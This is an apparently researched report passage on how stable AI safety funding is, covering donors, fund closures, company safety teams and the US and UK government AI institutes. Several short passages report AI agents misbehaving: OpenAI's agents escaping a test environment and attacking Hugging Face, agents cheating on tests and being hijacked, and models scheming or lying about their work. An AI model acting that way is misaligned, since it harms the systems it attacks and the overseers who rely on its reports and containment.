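A new donor would need people who know the field well enough to choose grants, and such people are scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that one new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI teams, about one for every $23 million it plans to commit in 2026, so even a few departures could delay a lot of funding.

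### Fortunes that depend on AI shares

Several donors could also lose money at the same time because their wealth depends partly on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly OpenAI stock. When the company restructured in October 2025, it valued the foundation's stake of about 26 percent at roughly $130 billion. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which is a large AI developer.

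The next wave of donors will be even more exposed. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), Olson expects the Anthropic and OpenAI stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

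Anthropic itself has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which would be about $75 billion at the same valuation. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the board did so after the first such rise, the fund would own 7 percent of a company worth 1.5 times as much, and its holding would be worth 2.1 times its baseline value. The fund's value could therefore rise faster than the share price.

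Independent AI safety groups may receive little of this money. Anthropic will own the fund, and the company describes possible uses such as helping workers displaced by AI and making large donations to nonprofits. It plans to keep its safety research in-house. Stockholders must also approve the pledge. The co-founders and staff can give to whatever they like, but founders and employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell shares.

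In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. A tenth of that each year would be $37 billion, about twenty times Manifund's estimate for all AI safety donors in 2026, though the money would go to many causes. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient might become, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

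TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny when it was most needed. Its example is Redwood Research, which received about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in afterward. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

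The danger depends on why the shares fall. If AI progress stalled, donors would have less money, but the most urgent risks might also recede. The worst case is a crash after a serious AI accident, because the need for safety work would grow as donors' wealth shrank. Shares could also crash because investors had overpaid, even as AI systems kept improving.

The OpenAI Foundation could afford to keep giving to AI safety even if its stake in OpenAI lost most of its value. Its estimated AI safety giving for 2026, $250 million, is less than 0.2 percent of what the stake was worth in October 2025. If the stake fell by four-fifths, giving the same amount each year would still take only about 1 percent of its value annually. But donors often cut back when they feel poorer, and the foundation's other programmes would compete for the money.

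Coefficient gives away a larger share of its main donors' wealth, so it has less room to absorb a fall in that wealth. It is on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026, from a fortune probably in the low tens of billions. It and Good Ventures have also committed $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 to global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). A long fall in Meta's share price might therefore hurt AI safety groups sooner than a fall in OpenAI's would.

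On October 22, 2026, Coefficient announced that, by default, it will immediately donate any shares it buys in companies that do AI safety or biosecurity work to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the policy is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work independent of any financial interest in the companies it funds.

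The policy addresses a conflict of interest but does little to protect grantees from a market fall. It doesn't change what Moskovitz or future donors from Anthropic own. If one of the companies succeeds, the profit will buy bed nets rather than give AI safety a reserve for bad years. Astralis goes further in one respect by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, though its donors may still own AI shares through ordinary investments.

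### Closures and missing money

No AI safety donor since FTX has failed on the same scale, but several smaller funders have shrunk, closed or never paid out what they announced. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants fell by about four-fifths in 2025. When it closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, three times what it had granted in 2025, so lack of money can't fully explain the drop. Its departing managers partly blamed friction with their parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy.

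About $2.8 million of the remainder is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had not published any grants by November 1. Someone who applied to the old fund in early 2026 might have dealt with three different organisations by the end of the year.

BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, now makes many of the smallest grants. By November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all in 2026. Most were for a few thousand dollars, but it also offers up to $200,000 to people who move into AI safety full-time. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. It has since transferred its own career-change programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Small grantees now have another place to apply, but much of the money comes from the same donor.

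The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, appears to be winding down. It had spent most of its money by the end of 2025 and announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026. Its first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum took over. A fund with a fixed sum runs out unless someone adds money, so its apparent closure is less surprising than the Long-Term Future Fund's.

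The Navigation Fund, a foundation created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. In 2025, that amount would have made it the fifth-largest donor on Manifund's list. Manifund believes the money never arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website. A research group that planned around the announcement would have had no grant agreement to enforce.

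The new OpenAI Foundation may eventually bring the field much more money, but so far it has also hired experienced grantmakers away from older donors. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left to join it in July 2026, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November. The foundation also hired a grantmaker from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease.

Having several donors helps with this kind of loss. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Frontier Model Forum's fund and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. It argues that diversified funding will help FAR.AI survive changes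 in the funding environment.

Within a year of those commitments, the Frontier Model Forum's fund had stopped announcing grants and Schmidt Sciences had fallen behind on its decisions. FAR.AI can still approach the other three, an advantage over a group with one donor. But they are less independent than they appear. Moskovitz now supplies almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and a large Open Philanthropy grant launched CSET in 2019. A group in FAR.AI's position could lose a small donor fairly safely, but might struggle if Moskovitz and Tuna withdrew.

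### When donors change their minds

A donor can also stay in the field but change what it funds. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that together made up less than 5 percent of the grantmaking Open Philanthropy directed each year. These areas reportedly included the moral status of digital minds, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and parts of the rationalist community around the discussion site LessWrong. A cut of this size would barely change Open Philanthropy's totals, but some groups in these areas had few other donors.

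Open Philanthropy's staff couldn't overrule the decision, because Good Ventures supplied most of their budget. They could recommend the affected groups to other donors, but few had as much money. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that philanthropists have an advantage because they can act under uncertainty and take risks, while governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders. That freedom helped Good Ventures support AI safety long before it was popular, but it also made the affected areas easy to leave. A federal agency that wanted to end a programme would normally have to deal with Congress first.

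Some of the work found other support. Macroscopic funds research on AI welfare, and Longview has run a private fund for work on digital minds. Other donors can also be unpredictable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. One part of the round, the Freedom Track, received $31.2 million, compared with the $2–4 million the fund had expected. Applicants benefited because the forecasts were too low, but they could hardly have used them to plan hiring.

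The fund's disputes over that round affected applicants. It formed a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on contested grants, then had to correct earlier messages saying the panel could approve or veto them. In October, it withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing the results. The recipient had already received a smaller, faster grant but lost the rest. Within two weeks of the announcement, the fund also lowered the round's total by about $1.4 million.

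Coefficient's plans have also changed quickly, so far mostly in grantees' favour. Berger warned in his March 2026 letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could grow later. Six months later, Coefficient was on track to nearly triple its AI giving. A group that relied on the March letter might have turned down good candidates it could have afforded to hire.

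Moskovitz has also resumed funding some of the people affected by the 2024 decision. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, lost Good Ventures' support while it was still dealing with the claim from FTX's estate. In 2026 Moskovitz became one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone's director announced that July, and pledged $10 million over its first year if it goes well.

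## Safety teams inside AI companies

An AI company is the only funder of its safety team. It pays the salaries, owns the chips and models, and approves what the team publishes. It can change any of these arrangements within days, usually without announcing it, and no law like the Impoundment Control Act restricts those changes.

### What a company provides

Salaries for senior safety staff are high. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a job leading its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That is more than 60 percent of the hypothetical five-person research group's yearly budget. Executives decide how many people a team can hire, and they can also move staff to other work at the same pay, which changes the team's mission but not its budget.

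Computing power is easier to lose, because product teams want the same chips. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reviewed each team's share every quarter, and that teams could ask for extra "flex" computing between reviews. By comparison, Congress normally sets a federal laboratory's budget once a year.

Company researchers can also study models before release and examine their internal workings. Outsiders can rarely do either with the best closed models, although government institutes test some unreleased models under agreements with the companies. Company researchers lose their access when they leave, or sooner if a manager restricts it.

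Safety teams that have a say over a model's release can usually only advise. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee can overrule the executives. The advice also depends on having time to test. Before launching its GPT-4o model in May 2024, OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, the *Washington Post* reported. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that the company had not cut corners.

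AI companies seldom publish what they spend on safety teams. Outsiders have to estimate it from team announcements, departures, staff counts and research papers, all of which can mislead. Companies announce new teams much more readily than closures. Papers appear months after the work, so a team that has just lost its computing resources can look productive for a while.

Departing staff don't always speak freely. Kahn reports that until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Public complaints from before May 2024 probably understate how many people were unhappy.

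### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. Leaders routinely rejected its requests for flex computing. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

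The pledge gave no yearly schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the 20 percent in the fourth year. At 5 percent a year, the team should have received about 4 percent of the July 2023 total during the ten months it existed. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team actually received around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

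That is well short of an even schedule, if both percentages refer to the same total. But it would just about fit the back-loaded one, so OpenAI might not have technically broken its promise by the time the team ended. The refused requests make it hard to believe the company was saving the computing for later. Unlike an appropriation, the pledge had no outside auditor or enforcer.

Office politics seems to have made things worse. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Staff revolted, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after that, because it had lost the only member with enough standing to argue for them. Another said the trouble had been there from the start. Either way, the team depended on one senior supporter, whereas the nonproliferation account has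 defenders on several congressional committees.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's request for comment on the team's access to computing power.

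More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during the year. This is one former employee's estimate and excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products.

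### OpenAI's later reorganisations

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. It ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left, partly to publish more freely. Its economic research went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other staff were to join other teams, though Brundage didn't specify which (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

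A month earlier, Altman had announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI closed the team in early 2026, after about 16 months, and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Since the team existed mainly to promote the mission, its closure is weak evidence about technical safety research.

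The changes in July 2026 affected far more technical work. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams under him, became interim head of safety systems. At the same time, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new role of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in less than two years. Gizmodo reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, attributed the change to the demands on safety, and that Achiam had resigned days earlier.

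A dispute later arose over whether OpenAI's Preparedness team, formed in October 2023, still existed. The team's first head moved to other research in 2024, and by spring 2025 the next head had stepped down and become an intern on a healthcare team. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

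OpenAI denied this. Its statement, included in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), describes separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper had described much the same arrangement, and Constantin found no sign that anyone lost a job. The two sides mostly disagree about whether people who work on separate subjects but share a boss are still a team. This distinction could matter for dangers that cross subjects, such as a model that hacks a laboratory to obtain biological data, because someone has to notice when two moderate risks add up to a serious one.

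OpenAI also lost executives outside its safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy among those who left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public. The safety losses were still heavy for one summer. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, they included Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, and the head of ethics, who had been in the job for less than a year.

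Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

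Outsiders can't settle that dispute without seeing the evidence. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings could discourage other employees from raising concerns, as the researchers argued in a public letter to the company's leaders (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The firings abruptly ended salaries that had been secure, along with the researchers' access to OpenAI's models.

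### Growth and cuts at other companies

OpenAI attracts more press coverage than its competitors, so its record may make company safety work look less stable than it is. Few safety staff counts from other companies are public, and not all of them show a decline.

| Group | Change in staff | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety and alignment | up 39% in 2023 and another 37% by August 2024 | the team |
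| Microsoft, responsible AI across the company | from 350 to over 400 during 2023 | the company |
| Microsoft, ethics and society team | from about 30 in 2020 to 7 in 2022, then none | press reports |
| OpenAI, AGI safety | from about 30 to about 16 in 2024 | a former employee |

The organisations reported the two increases, while the press or a former employee reported the two falls, as would be expected if companies publicise growth and leave others to report cuts. The groups also do quite different work. Microsoft's larger number covers product reviewers and policy staff, many of whom do this work part-time, while DeepMind's team does technical research on advanced AI.

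Google DeepMind has had a technical safety team for most of the past decade, which is the best evidence that such teams can last. The two growth rates in the table compound to about 90 percent over 20 months. Although the team has grown, its freedom to publish has narrowed. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. The company said its rules still allowed its teams to publish.

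Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 partly over safety, and the company has since hired some of the staff who left OpenAI. Leike joined within two weeks of resigning, to lead a team working on much the same problems. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, joined in August 2024 and left about six months later.

Anthropic has also loosened a major commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do so unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic instead promised more public reporting on risks. The change did not require a cut to the safety budget, but it left safety researchers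 at Anthropic with a much weaker written rule to cite if they thought the company should pause.

Meta has closed two such groups. In 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethicists who looked for possible harms in its products. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI, saying they would keep supporting responsible development across the company. Microsoft laid off the last of its ethics and society team in March 2023. It similarly said that it was still investing in responsible AI and had more people working on it across its products, and the company-wide count of those people for that year supports this.

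CNN reported that three safety staff left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the weeks before its Grok chatbot caused an international scandal in January 2026 by producing sexualised images of real people. Musk has argued that safety is everyone's job at xAI and that a separate department would mainly reassure outsiders. He has a point about departments with no power, but if safety is nobody's main job, it is hard to see who would insist on delaying a launch.

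### When a team ends but its work goes on

Companies nearly always respond to news of a closure by saying the work has moved, and often some of it has. OpenAI kept publishing alignment research after it ended Superalignment. In June 2024 it released a paper on finding human-readable concepts inside GPT-4, but the paper mostly reflects work done before the team closed, and two of its authors, Sutskever and Leike, had already left. There is better evidence that the work continued from 2025, when OpenAI published studies on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour and, with the nonprofit Apollo Research, on reducing models' tendency to scheme.

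Superalignment planned to use a large reserve of computing power to build, within four years, an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human. That plan ended. Superalignment's members could continue parts of it on other teams, but each part then had to compete with that team's own priorities.

Moving safety staff into product and research teams can also help. A specialist who sits with the people training a model hears about problems earlier and can get them fixed sooner, which a separate team that writes reports may struggle to do. But the specialist is less independent, because their manager is now usually responsible for shipping the model as well. OpenAI's 2026 merger made one executive, Glaese, responsible for both safety and shipping, including when a safety test conflicts with a launch date.

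Some safety work moves outside the company. In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. He can publish what he likes there, but he now depends on donors. Researchers also move from government and nonprofits into AI companies. Korbak worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research before both joined OpenAI, so in the October firings the field also lost the work they had left those jobs to do.

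### Why companies pay for safety

Companies have commercial reasons to fund much of this work. A business won't let an AI agent manage its accounts if the agent deletes files or lies about what it has done. Some safety research has also proved commercially valuable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems from human judgments of their behaviour, partly as a step toward alignment, and the same approach later made ChatGPT usable enough to sell. Safety also helps Anthropic attract customers and staff.

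Companies also have a legal reason to keep safety staff. A California statute in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. The European Union imposes similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Neither sets a minimum safety budget, but a company that dismissed everyone who tests its models would have trouble complying.

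These incentives favour work on problems that customers, courts or regulators can see. They are much weaker for research on systems that don't exist yet, or for a team whose most useful finding might be that the company should delay a profitable model. OpenAI's record fits this pattern. The three teams it undisputedly closed worked on future superintelligence, society's readiness for AGI and the company's mission, while its testing of new models for dangerous abilities has had named leaders throughout. But three closures at one company are a small sample, and the loss of a leader led to two of them.

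A stock market listing could weaken or strengthen a company's support for its safety teams. Investors may want fewer teams that bring in no revenue, and Constantin links the Preparedness changes to streamlining before OpenAI's expected listing. But a listed company must tell shareholders about major risks, and an incident like the Hugging Face attack would be much more expensive once it could lower the share price.

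### Is internal work the most fragile?

The claim is better supported for research plans than for pay. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of its Superalignment team and all seven people on its mission alignment team, so most of them presumably kept their salaries without interruption. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund had no such protection. Microsoft's layoffs and OpenAI's October firings are exceptions, but large AI companies can usually pay a few dozen researchers even in a bad year.

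A safety team's mission, however, can end abruptly. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team a four-year goal but ended the team after ten months, slightly longer than the Future Fund lasted. An AI company can make such a decision in one meeting. Congress was slower to abandon the plutonium fuel plant, which wasted money but gave the plant's staff time to plan.

Internal safety work can last, as it has at DeepMind, but without budgets from any of these companies nobody can say how typical that team is. Nonprofits close too, often with less press coverage than OpenAI received when it moved seven people. Company teams differ in how little their members can take with them when they leave. A nonprofit that loses a donor can look for another without giving up its work. Researchers who leave a company may find a new employer quickly, as Leike did, but they leave behind the unreleased models they were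 studying, the chips they were using and often their unpublished results.

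## The US and UK government AI institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. They can test some AI companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Neither has had a large budget cut, but the American one no longer has a permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

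### The American centre under three names

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. MeriTalk describes its mission as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, the standards agency, with no appropriation of its own. In March 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute that year.

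Some of its first leaders came from the AI safety field. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, lists Elizabeth Kelly as director and Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had founded ARC, the nonprofit that returned its FTX grant. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. It tested one model from each company jointly with the British institute and published the results by the end of the year.

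President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Kelly left the next month. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reports that the institute played no part in that winter's AI summit in Paris and narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE. As the title suggests, the administration still planned in May 2025 to keep "safety" in the name. According to an Axios source who had seen an early draft of the announcement, the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities.

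On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". According to MeriTalk, CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in government. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with foreign systems, look for back doors in models from rival countries, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

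NIST (2026) described the centre's work in a March presentation. Its five focus areas included spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. Its technical work was closer to the old institute's. Staff tested models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, sometimes before release. Their agreements with developers let them try to break a model's safeguards without violating its terms of service. They had built a system that automatically searches for ways to hijack AI agents and published research on how agents cheat on tests. They had also published two reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of them about how the models repeat Communist Party narratives.

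In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the US centre and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The acting director is now Arvind Raman, the head of NIST. The Senate confirmed Raman, an engineer from Purdue University, in May, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026).

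In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre then changed its name again, and by November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the AI industry. Others think a closer connection to the President might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

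A national security tester has good reasons to brief White House officials. But the arrangement began while the centre was publishing nothing, so outsiders can't check whether its findings have changed. Because the arrangement is informal, Congress also has no order or budget line to examine.

| | 2024 | Spring 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
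| Main emphasis | safety and trust | innovation, security, competition with China | as in spring 2026 |
| Yearly money | up to $10 million | up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Head | Elizabeth Kelly | one dismissed within days, then Chris Fall | NIST's head, acting |
| Reports to | NIST | NIST | NIST and, informally, the White House |
| Public reports | guidelines and model tests | guidelines, research and model tests | stopped |

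Someone who looked only at the money would conclude that almost nothing had happened to the centre since 2024.

### What the $10 million guarantees

The wording of the appropriation does not guarantee the centre this amount, even though the figure has been steady. Federal Budget IQ quotes the 2026 explanatory statement, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and lets it spend "up to" $10 million of that through the centre. Because the $10 million is only a maximum, NIST could spend $6 million there and the rest on other AI work without going against the statement.

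Spending has also changed much more than appropriations have. NIST's 2027 budget request gives figures for the agency's AI work as a whole and doesn't separate out the centre's share. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for this work but obligated only $38.2 million, leaving about a quarter unused that year. For 2026 it planned to obligate $70.0 million, an increase of 83 percent, although its appropriation rose by only 10 percent, to $56.0 million. It presumably planned to draw on the leftover money.

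The same request would raise the centre's budget to $27 million. Gates and Szakal put the new total at $28 million in their June presentation, probably because they counted $0.9 million twice. NIST requested $17.0 million more for AI than in 2026, with $0.9 million to cover higher costs and $16.1 million to expand the centre. Adding the $16.1 million to the centre's "base" of $11 million gives about $27 million. That base seems to be the original $10 million plus the $0.9 million for higher costs, so adding the full $17.0 million counts the $0.9 million again and gives $28 million.

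NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". The money would pay for 34 new posts, including scientists who evaluate models and specialists in cyberattacks. Salaries and benefits would take about a third of the increase in the first year, partly because NIST doesn't expect to fill every post at once. Much of the rest would go to contracts, services and equipment.

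NIST might struggle to fill those posts. It budgeted between $143,913 and $169,279 for each AI evaluation scientist. The top of that range is less than a third of the $555,000 OpenAI offered for the head of its Preparedness team, a more senior job.

In the request, NIST also planned to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. If the halt continues, the centre will miss even the lower target. Lack of money would not be a good excuse, because NIST set that target assuming no increase.

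In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST's AI work, including the centre. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) then proposed up to $15 million for the centre, 50% more than in 2026, in a bill that would cut funding for NIST's laboratories overall. Some of the centre's money would have to pay for a new grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location, so the amount left for testing models could rise by much less than $5 million.

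The summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other agencies. The centre probably can't begin most of the planned hiring while the current stopgap law is in force, even though the White House and House appropriators both want it to grow.

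### A bill to put the centre into law

The executive branch created the centre, and no law requires the Commerce Secretary to keep it. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would require the centre by law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and require the Commerce Secretary to establish it within 60 days and appoint a director within three months.

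The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte said that was too little for the centre's duties and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher amount and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

The bill would authorize this money but not supply it. If it passed, appropriators could still provide $10 million or, as with the asteroid survey, nothing. House appropriators have already proposed less for 2027 than Obernolte's committee would authorize. The authorization would mainly give the centre's supporters a higher figure to cite.

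The bill would also protect the centre only temporarily, because the law would expire five years after it took effect. If the President signed it in January 2027, the centre's legal basis would end in January 2032, about four months into the last year for which the bill suggests funding. Unless Congress renewed the law, the centre would then depend again on the executive branch's willingness to keep it.

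The bill addresses some of the centre's practical problems. The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the Vice President's, a little under $300,000. This would narrow the pay gap with AI companies, though only for a small group. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment. The centre would also have to report its budget to Congress every year, which would make a cut easier to notice.

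But the bill would not have prevented the halt in publication. The director would have to publish standards and guidelines, but could choose whether to publish evaluations of particular models. Information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate that developer's activities. These protections may be necessary to persuade companies to take part, because the centre could not require them to. Under these rules, the centre could meet all its legal duties while the public learned very little about the models it tested.

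The bill would also allow close contact with the White House, since the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. The main improvement over the present arrangement would be that the law would set out this relationship openly.

The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the centre has support in both parties, but its progress may depend on which bill includes it. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a wider AI law that would include the centre and override many state AI laws. If Congress takes up the centre only as part of that law, a dispute over state powers could delay it.

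### Britain's institute

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, expanding its work over the same period.

The £100 million was start-up money meant to last more than a year, so the UK institute's current £66 million a year is not a cut of a third. The American institute never had a promise like the one the UK government made in November 2023, which was to continue the task force's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the UK institute could show that it still needed the money.

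The promise was not legally binding, and its first real test came in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservative government. A month later the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, saying the money had never been set aside. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the government gave it about £240 million in the Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. That is £80 million a year if it covers three years or £60 million if four, broadly in line with the £66 million the institute reports.

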